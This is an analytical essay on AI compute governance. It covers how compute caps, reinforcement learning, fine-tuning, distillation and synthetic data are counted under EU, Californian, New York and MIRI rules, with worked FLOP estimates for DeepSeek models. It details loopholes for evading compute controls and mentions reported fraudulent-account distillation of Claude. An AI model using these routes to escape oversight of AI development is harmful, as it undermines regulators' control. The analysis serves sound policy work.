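An automatic schedule needs a rate, but estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If the cap fell threefold a year while the compute needed fell tenfold, then after three years a run at the cap would have 37 times the effective compute the cap was meant to allow. If the rates were reversed, the cap would by then be 37 times stricter than necessary and would forbid many harmless models. A tenfold schedule would also take MIRI's cap from 10^24 to 10^20 in four years, and one H100 can perform 10^20 operations in just over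 two days.

Kumar and Manning's relative threshold couldn't serve as a ceiling. Without a cap, it would rise with the largest training run. Under a cap, the largest run would stop growing, so the threshold would stay fixed while methods improved.

The remaining option is to write the cap in effective compute, so that the raw compute it allows falls as measured algorithmic progress increases. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. The measurements would also come late, because researchers can see that an ability needs less compute than before only after somebody has used less to train a model with that ability. A ceiling could use either a falling schedule or an effective-compute limit, but either would need frequent review and a large margin for error.

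### Runs too small to find

Lowering the limit works only while inspectors can find the training runs that exceed it. *The Closing Window* argues that continued progress would eventually make those runs impossible to find. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, training moves from large monitored data centres to clusters that nobody monitors. Barnett thinks controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible at some point, for example if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model.

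The largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, can perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training today would fit into a one-year run on that cluster after roughly 4.8 years if the compute required falls threefold each year, 2.3 years if it falls tenfold, and 1.3 years if it falls sixtyfold. For a one-year run on a single H100, the figures are 7.3, 3.5 and 2.0 years.

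At any of the three rates, then, a hidden run would be able to produce an ability less than eight months after a legal run at 10^24 first could. A government could respond by cutting the cap to 10^22, which would make the hidden run illegal but no easier to find.

Distributed training, in which many separate clusters work on one model over ordinary networks, could bring that moment forward. Each cluster might be small enough to escape monitoring while their combined compute was far above the cap. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, having internet providers look for suspicious data traffic, or relying on intelligence agencies. But smaller clusters are harder to track, and competent adversaries might be able to disguise their traffic.

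Barnett works for the organisation that drafted the agreement, and he gives no date for when monitoring would fail. But Pilz and colleagues, who were not arguing for a cap, reached a similar conclusion in 2023. They thought a pause in AI development would probably work only while few developers could build the dangerous models. During a long pause, the access effect would gradually enable more developers to build them. Even with global coordination and strict oversight of compute, they wrote, full control "may remain an elusive goal".

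Capping the leading developers could also weaken defence against harmful uses of AI. In an open market, the largest developers stay ahead and can use their stronger models for defence, for example to find security flaws before others exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues note that this lead shrinks if the leaders' models stop getting more useful beyond some level, because others keep catching up. A legal cap could have much the same effect, because law-abiding leaders would stay at the limit while violators with small clusters approached it and perhaps passed it. The leaders could still run many more copies of their models, but that wouldn't help much in fields such as biology, where attack may be easier than defence.

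### Restricting research

Because of these difficulties, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. In a version MIRI describes, developers doing runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use any algorithm that existed before the agreement took effect. If inspectors found a newer algorithm in the training code, they would treat it as evidence of illegal research.

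The restrictions wouldn't have to stop progress completely. If a dangerous ability initially needs a hundred times the compute the cap allows, it stays out of reach for ten years as long as the compute needed falls by less than a factor of about 1.6 a year. If it initially needs only ten times the cap, the yearly factor has to stay below about 1.26. Nearly all the central estimates of this factor for recent years are far above both figures.

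A cap might slow progress even without a ban on research if efficiency gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the improvements available to small training runs added up to less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. If that rate held under a cap, a hundredfold margin would last about eleven years.

But their own experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, and a run at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would be ten million times larger. By Kumar and Manning's count, the first models passed that cap in 2021. At that size, developers already get much of the benefit of inventions that work better at scale, so a cap would stop that benefit from growing without removing it. Companies that couldn't train larger models would also have a strong reason to look for methods suited to smaller ones.

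If the gains come mainly from better data, a cap would slow them much less. In the experiment that crossed old and new recipes with old and new datasets, data accounted for most of a 1.57-fold yearly gain, even though the runs were very small. At that rate, a hundredfold margin would last almost exactly a decade, but the real rate could well be higher because the experiment left out synthetic and expert-written data.

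Data is also hard to freeze. MIRI expects its agreement to limit improvements in data quality "to some extent". Inspectors could read the training data of a monitored run, but deciding whether a new set of mathematics problems counts as a forbidden improvement would be harder than recognising a new training algorithm. They wouldn't see the data for runs below 10^22 FLOP.

Enforcement would otherwise depend on watching people. *The Closing Window* suggests tracking AI researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. Fairly few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret programme might attract attention. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states may not let inspectors into classified programmes. Mistakes would also be hard to correct, because inspectors can in principle seize chips they find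 but cannot make a public method secret again. Barnett classes continued progress in methods as almost impossible to reverse.

AI systems that can do AI research would weaken these controls the most. Interviews and travel records wouldn't reveal their work, and they would need far less hardware to run than to train. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. MIRI's draft would let people keep using models that predate the agreement. If any of them could do AI research, that research could continue on clusters too small for inspectors to notice.

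How much AI researchers could achieve under a fixed limit depends on where improvements in AI come from. An AI researcher limited to 16 H100s could hardly test an idea that helps only in very large training runs, but it could write, filter and test training data. Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to act before companies build models that can automate AI research.

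## How should fine-tuning and reinforcement learning be counted?

Regulators need a rule for what counts toward a model's compute total. Post-training is hard to count because an operation used for reinforcement learning can add far more ability than one used for further pre-training. A plain sum counts both equally, so a model's abilities can change a great deal while its total hardly changes. Where a compute threshold triggers scrutiny, some models therefore escape it. Under a cap that leaves older models in use, developers could improve those models beyond the level of ability the cap was meant to allow.

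### Ability gained per operation

The usual example is OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. An essay by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which is o1 set to reason at length before it answers. GPT-4o scores 48% and o1-high 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. On the hardest MATH problems, the scores are 50% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same compute for more pre-training would have barely changed the scores.

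The regression by Mertens and colleagues used a different exam but supports the same conclusion. By their estimate, 10% more compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.03, which would raise a score of 48% to just under 49%.

The comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o or disclosed how much compute the extra training took, so both are Epoch AI's guesses. o1-high also writes much longer answers than GPT-4o, so part of the gain comes from computation during use, which training compute does not include.

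More is known about DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base version of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek gave the model questions, mostly in mathematics and programming, and the model wrote a group of answers to each. Each training step favoured the answers that scored above their group's average. Over about 8,000 steps, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from about 10% to 71%. Its answers also grew longer during training, so this gain too comes partly from extra computation during use.

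Epoch AI's essay puts the compute for this stage at one-fifth of V3's pre-training. The figure comes from Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025), which multiplies

8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion active parameters × 8 operations

to get about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, against about 3 × 10^24 for pre-training. Of the 8 operations per parameter and token, 4 go into writing the answer and 4 into the backward pass. The numbers of questions and answers per step are borrowed from DeepSeek's earlier work, and Epoch AI calls them the largest source of uncertainty.

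The estimate now looks much too high. *DeepSeek R1*, a web summary of the model's training, lists 101,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s for R1-Zero, about 4% of the 2.66 million hours for V3's pre-training. To perform the estimated 6 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, each chip would have had to run at about 170% of its peak 16-bit speed, or 85% of its 8-bit peak. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips run at only 5–20% of peak speed during reinforcement learning, because they are used less efficiently when a model is generating answers. At that rate, 101,000 hours of 16-bit arithmetic would total 2 × 10^22 to 7 × 10^22 FLOP. If the chips used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, the upper end would be about 1.4 × 10^23.

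If the reported hours are right, the same jump in the AIME score took perhaps 1–2% of pre-training compute instead of 20%, which strengthens the case for reinforcement learning. The hours also suggest that the usual total for the finished DeepSeek-R1, 4 × 10^24 FLOP, is too high. That total is roughly V3's pre-training compute plus two stages of 6 × 10^23 FLOP each.

### Why a fixed weight would not work

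A regulator could try to correct the compute total by giving post-training operations more weight. If the first reasoning models gained as much from 10% extra compute as they would have from a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, each operation of reasoning training improved them as much as 90 extra operations of pre-training would have.

But no single weight would be right for long, because the value of reinforcement learning depends on the model it starts from. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) explains that V3's pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code. The base model could therefore already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning only had to find the good ones and make them more frequent. Much of the improvement came from operations DeepSeek had already performed in pre-training.

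*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested this dependence on very small models. It fixed a total compute budget, stopped pre-training at various points and used the rest for reinforcement learning. With small budgets, using nearly all the compute for pre-training worked best, because extra reinforcement learning could not make up for a weak starting point. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. These models are thousands of times smaller than the ones regulators worry about, so the percentages probably don't carry over, but the results show that the value of an operation can change during a single model's training.

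The operations within reinforcement learning differ as well. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides them into writing attempts, updating the parameters and running the model that grades the attempts. With the same total compute, a developer can train a larger model for fewer steps or a smaller one for more. Wilhelm recommends that researchers report the split along with the total. A regulator using a trigger could ask for the same breakdown and examine models with a lot of reinforcement learning more closely, but a cap needs a single number at which training must stop.

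### How large the share has become

When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI, so it hardly mattered how they counted the rest. By 2025, the compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and Epoch AI expected it could soon make up most of the total training compute.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million chip-hours in its authors' own model-building pipeline, or 17% of all compute excluding that used to generate data in advance. Most of that time went into generating the model's attempts at tasks. Chips do fewer operations per hour in reinforcement learning than in other training, so its share of FLOP is probably lower. It would be about 9% at the midpoints of the utilisation ranges Epoch AI assumes, which are 12.5% for reinforcement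 learning and 25% for other training.

Companies with closed frontier models seem to have published no comparable figures, and they may well spend a larger share. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* predicts that the share will keep growing as models write longer chains of reasoning and learn to carry out multi-step tasks.

### Adding up, comparing and capping separately

The EU and California both use a cumulative count. The European Commission counts all the compute a developer uses on a model from the start of its main pre-training run, including for changes after release. If a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 1.5 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning a year later, the model crosses the 10^25 threshold and the developer has to notify the Commission. California's SB 53 similarly counts the compute from the original training run together with any the developer later uses for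 fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* uses the same method for a cap of 10^27 FLOP, and also includes the compute used to prepare the fine-tuning data.

For general-purpose models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. It's unclear whether this includes the compute used to generate the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. By Epoch AI's formula for R1-Zero, leaving it out would halve the reinforcement learning compute counted for that model.

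Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original carried systemic risk, the new provider takes on the full set of duties for such models. Otherwise, it mainly has to document what it changed and the data it used. Customers who fine-tune a model through a developer's online service may not count as modifiers, because the developer keeps control of the parameters.

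If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the line is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. This fallback can be far stricter than the main rule. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the main rule sets the line at 10^26, but if the developer keeps its compute secret, the line may drop to a thirtieth of that, which increases the burden on companies that build on the model.

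MIRI's draft agreement sets an absolute limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training runs. Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, it is the only one with a strict limit for post-training alone. Scher and colleagues define post-training to include any training of a model that existed before the agreement, so a developer could not escape the limit by calling its work continued pre-training.

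The table shows how these rules differ by applying them to both estimates of R1-Zero's compute. It applies the one-third rule as if a company other than DeepSeek had done the training.

| Rule | Line | If R1-Zero took 6 × 10^23 FLOP | If it took 2–7 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 in total | Below, at about 4 × 10^24 | Below, at just over 3 × 10^24 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 in total | Below | Below |
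| Aguirre's cap | 10^27 in total | Below | Below |
| EU one-third rule | About 10^24 for the modification | Below | Far below |
| MIRI's post-training limit | 10^23 for the modification | Six times too high, so forbidden | Below, so allowed with approval |

Neither estimate is close to the one-third threshold. MIRI's limit of 10^23 would have prohibited the training based on Epoch AI's original estimate, but probably not based on the reported hours. Even then, a run of this size would need approval, which inspectors could have refused, so their judgement would matter more than the limit.

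### Small modifications with large effects

The one-third rule is based on the assumption that modifications using little compute change a model only slightly. The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to significantly change how general, capable or risky a model is. R1-Zero shows that a modification far below the threshold can have the same effect.

Fine-tuning can take even less compute. To make the finished R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the V3 base model on two passes through about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions written by a model it had already trained to reason. If each example has 8,000 tokens, as Epoch AI guesses, this took 6 × 37 billion × 12.8 billion operations, or about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which is a thousandth of V3's pre-training compute. Epoch AI concludes that a limited amount of such fine-tuning is enough to turn a base model into a competent reasoner.

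Under MIRI's draft, a run of that size would need no approval. On MIRI's assumptions, 16 H100s are fast enough to finish it in about two days, but memory is a bigger obstacle. The draft also limits an unmonitored cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, and V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 1,340 gigabytes in 16-bit format, before counting the extra memory needed for training. A smaller model, or one stored in a shorter number format, would fit more easily.

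Many companies fine-tune models, most of them for narrow and harmless purposes, and the European Commission doesn't think each should become a provider with legal duties. It favors a simple compute threshold because it wants criteria that are easy to check, especially for smaller firms. A company can estimate its own compute much more easily than it can measure a change in risk.

The Commission sets the threshold at a third of the original model's training compute so that it treats large and small models equally. Reaching it takes about a third as much data as the original training, whatever the model's size. This reasoning suits further training on ordinary text, but it suits reinforcement learning less well because the developer generates the data during training and a small amount of data can have a large effect.

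The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it forward-looking. It justifies the rule by saying that the original provider cannot foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should allow for them in its own risk assessment. But only providers of models with systemic risk have to make such an assessment, and V3's pre-training used less than a third of the compute at which a model is presumed to have systemic risk. Unless the Commission designated V3 as a model with systemic risk, nobody would have to assess the dangers of V3 or of a reasoning model built from it.

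This gap is tolerable for a trigger, because the Commission can designate a model once its abilities become apparent. The Commission could also narrow the gap by requiring companies to report reinforcement learning above some modest amount, without treating them as full providers.

### Modifications by several companies in turn

Several companies can successively modify a model with public weights. Suppose the original took 5 × 10^24 FLOP and three companies in turn each add 30% to the total so far. The totals are then 6.5 × 10^24, 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25. The last version exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk, even though no company added more than a third of the compute already used.

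The guidelines do not explain how to treat such a chain. They require a provider that starts from existing weights to include the compute used to produce them when it checks its model against the 10^25 threshold. But the third company isn't a provider under the one-third rule, so it appears to have no duty to add up the compute. The guidelines also do not specify whether the "original model" is the first in the chain or the version that a company received. If it is the latter, the amount of compute a company can add without becoming a provider grows with every step.

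Scher and colleagues set their limits per training run and include no rule for adding up runs by different parties. Ten runs of 10^23 FLOP on the same model would together equal the draft's limit for a whole new model. Inspectors would see each of these runs in advance and could refuse the later ones. They would not see runs below 10^22 FLOP, and eleven runs just under that size could together exceed the post-training limit.

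The obvious remedy is to attach a running total of training compute to the model, and have everyone who trains it further add their own compute and pass on the new total. This takes little extra work when the total is used as a trigger, because companies already have to document their models and a missing entry does limited harm. But the total can overstate the gain in capability. If one company fine-tunes a model for legal work and the next fine-tunes it for medical records, the second may benefit little from the first company's training. Several rounds of reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming are more likely to build on each other.

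A cap would need a compute total that nobody could falsify. Anyone can copy public weights, train the copy in private, and either release it without disclosing how it was trained or not release it at all. If it is released, inspectors would have to work out from the model alone how much training it had received, and no reliable method for that seems to exist. Even with well-defined totals, a cap therefore depends on detecting training runs as they happen.

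### Old models above the cap

A purely cumulative rule would not work for the older models above 10^24 FLOP that MIRI's draft would leave in use. Their totals already exceed the cap, so the rule would either forbid all further training, including harmless fine-tuning by a hospital or a school, or exempt them altogether. A separate allowance for post-training would permit some further training while still limiting it.

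The allowance then becomes the limit that matters most. A developer who wants the most capable AI has little reason to train a new model under the cap when it can start from an old one that had ten or a hundred times as much pre-training. The cap on new models keeps AI capability below the intended ceiling only if developers can't raise old models above it, which depends on how much capability 10^23 FLOP can add.

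Epoch AI's formula implies that 10^23 FLOP would let a model of V3's design generate and learn from about 84 million answers of 4,000 tokens each. If the reported chip-hours for R1-Zero are right, DeepSeek probably used less compute than that to raise the model's AIME score from 10% to 71%. The limit would therefore allow a similar gain on any comparable base model that had not yet had such training. Many recent models have already had it, and improving them further might take much more compute.

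A fixed limit on post-training, such as MIRI's 10^23 FLOP, becomes tighter as models grow, because a model with ten times as many active parameters can generate only a tenth as many answers with the same compute. The EU's one-third rule instead allows more post-training for models that were trained with more compute. Someone modifying a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could use more than 300 times MIRI's limit before becoming a provider. That is acceptable for deciding who must do the paperwork, but too loose to hold old models at their present level.

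Better methods would also let developers achieve more within the allowance. If reinforcement learning became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a run of 10^23 FLOP would achieve what now takes 9 × 10^23, more than even the high estimate for R1-Zero. Scher and colleagues write that an innovation making much better use of fine-tuning would pose a major risk to their agreement, and that there might be little warning of it.

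Reinforcement learning would also be hard to detect. Under MIRI's proposal, inspectors would begin by checking whether chips are running existing models, which is allowed, or training new ones. In reinforcement learning, the chips spend most of their time running the model to write answers, and only the updates to its parameters distinguish the work from ordinary use. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently, which would help the inspectors somewhat by slowing down unmonitored training. By MIRI's figures, which assume 50% utilisation, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need 73 days to reach 10^23 FLOP, but at the 5–20% that Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning, it would need between six months and two years.

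## How should distillation and synthetic data be counted?

A developer can use less compute to train a new model by having it learn from a stronger one. Much of the computation behind the new model's ability then comes from the stronger model's training, which most rules leave out of the new model's total. Rules differ on whether to count the compute that the stronger model uses to generate training data. Depending on these choices, the total for a single small model can vary by a factor of nearly 200.

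### How a student learns from a teacher

Developers can distil a model by copying its output probabilities. In ordinary pre-training, a text supplies only the token that really came next. In distillation, the teacher also reads the text and gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training software adjusts the student to match. At each position, it reduces

−Σ p(x) × ln q(x)

where x runs over all possible tokens, p(x) is the teacher's probability for a token and q(x) the student's. Ordinary pre-training uses the same formula, with p equal to 1 for the real next token and 0 for all others. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a text supplies only "Canberra". A teacher might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 7%, so the student also learns that Sydney is a natural mistake and "Tuesday" is not. Because it learns more from each token, the student needs less training to reach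 a given level.

Developers can also have the teacher write answers, explanations or whole textbooks, and train the student on them like any other text. This works even if the developer can't see the teacher's probabilities, and it lets the developer filter what the student learns from. For example, if the teacher solves a hard problem once in ten attempts and a program can check the answers, the developer can keep only the correct solutions. The student then learns from better work than the teacher usually produces, but each correct solution takes about ten attempts to generate.

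Distillation and synthetic data both involve three amounts of compute, as an essay by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team explains. Training the student model takes the usual six operations per student parameter per token, and the teacher model's forward passes for the student take two per teacher parameter per token. Training the teacher often takes far more compute than either, but the usual total includes only the student's training.

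### How much compute the usual total leaves out

DistilBERT, a small version of Google's language model BERT from 2019, was an early example of distillation. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Anyone who judged DistilBERT by the compute used in its own training run would have greatly underestimated its capability. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about today's models.

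Synthetic data usually adds much less to the total. Microsoft used GPT-4o, a stronger model, to write a large part of phi-4's training data. Epoch AI estimates that this took compute equal to about 25% of phi-4's pre-training budget, and calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. Counting the compute used to generate data would therefore change most models' totals by less than the error in many outside estimates, unless developers discard most of what they generate.

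By 2025, distillation had become common among leading developers. Meta used a larger model, Behemoth, to teach the small and medium versions of Llama 4. Moonshot, a Chinese company, used models to build practice environments for its Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. The compute used to build such environments is hard to attribute, because much of it never appears as text in the training data.

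Some developers also distil other companies' models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*, Anthropic later reported campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since that disclosure.

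In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. They name DeepSeek's V3 and R1 among the models that benefited. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) notes that the agencies also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data.

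China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a newspaper's claim of one such case, in which the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data.

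Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and favours export controls against China, and its post doesn't measure how much their models gained. Even if its numbers are right, the exchanges took very little compute. If each was 5,000 tokens long and the teacher had 100 billion active parameters (both guesses), all 16 million took about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about one six-hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Adding that to the students' training compute would hardly change their totals. Nearly all the compute behind the copied abilities went into training Claude.

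### What the EU's guidelines count

The AI Act's recitals mention synthetic data. The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to a model's capabilities. An annex applies this rule to particular cases, and the Commission says its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves.

| Compute used for | Counted? | Stated reason |
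|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | The discarded samples were necessary to obtain the selected ones |
| Training weights that the developer merges, averages or starts from | Yes | None beyond the general rule |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing | No | They don't improve capabilities |
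| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No | They help only through lessons that people learn |
| Training a teacher model | No | None |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | None |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No | None |

These rules apply to the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. The 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models covers only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so it seems to exclude all synthetic data generation.

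Discarded samples are hard to distinguish from failed experiments. Suppose a developer generates ten batches of mathematics problems and finds nine of them useless. It must count all ten if it treats them as one project with a filter, but only the last if it describes them as nine failed experiments followed by a success.

The exclusion for public data makes sense for text that developers collect from the web, where nobody can reliably tell which pages a model wrote. But the annex doesn't require the data to come from someone else. A developer could apparently publish its own synthetic data, train on it and leave out the compute used to generate it, even though it knows how it made the data.

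Developers who use another company's model as a teacher have to count the compute the model used to generate their private data, but they may not know the amount. The provider may not disclose the model's size, and a reasoning model may generate thousands of hidden tokens before each answer. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a draft for public comment, acknowledged this problem and noted that a developer who buys a finished dataset may not know how many samples the seller rejected. The draft allowed reasonable estimates if developers documented their method, and the final annex permits estimates in general, within a set margin of error.

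Merging combines the parameters of several models, for example by averaging them. The annex counts the compute used to train all the combined weights but doesn't specify how to count it when the models share a base model. Suppose a developer merges three fine-tuned versions of a base model that took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Counting the base once gives just over 4 × 10^24 FLOP, but counting it three times gives more than 1.2 × 10^25 and puts the merged model above the threshold. Counting it once is more sensible because the developer trained the base only once.

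The annex also treats reused weights and distillation differently, although both pass on ability from an earlier model. If a student model starts from some of its teacher's layers, the compute used to train those layers counts toward the student's total. None of the teacher's compute counts if the student instead starts from random parameters and learns from the teacher's outputs.

A reward model grades another model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and good grading can greatly improve results. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers partly credited such models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Training a reward model can require millions of sample answers. The annex excludes this compute but doesn't mention the compute used to run the finished reward model. That compute should probably count under the general rule. Developers can also get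 grading from outside. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, in effect using it as a reward model.

The annex doesn't mention a teacher's passes over existing text either. When a student learns from the teacher's output probabilities, the teacher may generate no new text, so the rule on synthetic data doesn't clearly apply. The exclusion for teachers covers only the compute used to train them. These passes contribute to the student's ability, so they seem to count under the general rule.

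It is also unclear whether a developer's smaller version of its own model counts as a new model. The Commission treats all development by the same provider after the large pre-training run as part of one model, and mentions distillation as a technique that makes models hard to separate. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that smaller variants of a general-purpose model keep its status. That seems right for a version made by shrinking the original weights. A student model with its own large pre-training run is probably a separate model, as the AI Office's draft explicitly stated.

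### One student, four totals

To see the effect of these rules, suppose a student model with 30 billion parameters trains on 15 trillion tokens generated by a teacher model. Training the student takes 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The teacher has 100 billion active parameters and took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Generating the tokens takes 2 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

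| What enters the total | Student's total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own training, with public data | 2.7 × 10^24 | No | No |
| The above and the writing of private data | 5.7 × 10^24 | No | No |
| The same, with nine in ten samples discarded | about 3.3 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| All of the above and the teacher's training | over 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The first three totals follow the EU's rules. Publishing the data reduces the total without changing the student. With private data, the student crosses the EU's threshold once the developer rejects more than about 59% of the samples. A higher rejection rate may well mean better data and a stronger student, but it can also mean the teacher was bad at the task.

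If the student instead learned from the teacher's probabilities on 15 trillion tokens of existing text, the teacher's passes would again take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would be 5.7 × 10^24 if those passes count and 2.7 × 10^24 if they don't.

### How other rules treat the teacher

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). At Heim and Koessler's price for 2024, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the data and training the student in the example would have cost about $4 million, or about $23 million if nine in ten samples were discarded, so the clause would have covered only the more expensive version.

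The clause had other gaps. It defined distillation as using a larger model to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent abilities, so it would not have covered a student larger than its teacher. Someone would also have had to judge whether the abilities were similar enough, which requires the kind of testing that a compute threshold is meant to postpone.

Governor Hochul signed the amended Act on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed the distillation clause and adopted California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. The final text, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same cumulative count as California and does not mention teacher models or synthetic data. Under both this law and California's SB 53, a developer could reasonably report 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP for the student model,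 however many samples it discarded.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose a much broader count that includes all the compute a developer uses to produce the final system, including data generation and the training of teachers. They say that leaving teachers out creates a "distillation loophole", which they also find in recommendations from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They read the Commission's draft guidelines as counting teachers, although the draft had no explicit rule on this. The final guidelines exclude teachers.

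DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from DeepSeek-R1, but its widely quoted budget of about $6 million leaves out R1's training. The finished R1 was built on V3's base model, so adding the two models' training totals could count V3's pre-training twice.

Casper and colleagues would exempt resources that anyone can obtain for free, such as open models and datasets. Everybody can already use these resources, and the records of how they were made are often poor. To prevent abuse, they suggest regulators might still count resources that the developer itself released in the six months or so before starting work on the new model. This would close the gap in the EU's rules that benefits developers who publish their own synthetic data just before training on it.

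Their rule covers compute that a developer directly incurs through its own work, purchases and partnerships. If the developer in the example trained the teacher itself, the student's total is over 5 × 10^26. If it bought access to another company's teacher, the total seems to include only the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, not the compute used to train it. The rule therefore closes the loophole for companies that distil their own models but leaves it mostly open for the outsiders Anthropic complains about.

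Regulating any model that exceeds either a cost threshold or a compute threshold could help when a developer uses another company's model to produce training data. The developer may not know how many operations that model performed, but it has an invoice. It would also find it harder to stay under both thresholds than under one, because expert-written data is expensive but takes almost no compute, while synthetic data can be cheap but take a lot. Invoices are less useful when a developer uses fraudulent accounts or resold subscriptions.

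Casper and colleagues would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. The Commission exempts testing but counts all training that changes the model's parameters, whatever its purpose. Casper and colleagues would let developers estimate what they can't measure, but would require them to file itemised reports that auditors can check. Regulators would revise the rules regularly.

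### Should the teacher's training count?

A total that leaves out the teacher can badly understate what a student can do. The student in the example would count as 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP even if it matched models that took ten times as much compute to train without a teacher. Counting the teacher would also treat distillation the same way as reused weights, and it would prevent developers from staying below a threshold by putting most of their compute into an unreleased teacher and selling only the students.

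But counting the teacher's compute can overstate a student's ability just as badly. A model with one billion parameters that trains on a trillion tokens uses about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Adding the same teacher's compute would raise its total to more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP, over five times the thresholds in California and New York, although a model that small cannot absorb most of what the teacher can do. Leading companies routinely distil their small models from large ones, so a rule that always counted the teacher would cover nearly all of those small models.

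Adding the teacher's compute to each student's total would also count the same training run many times. If the teacher had 20 students like the one in the example, their recorded totals would sum to about 10^28 FLOP, although training all the models and writing the synthetic data took only about 6 × 10^26. Dividing the teacher's compute among the students wouldn't solve this, because a student doesn't become less capable when the teacher trains another.

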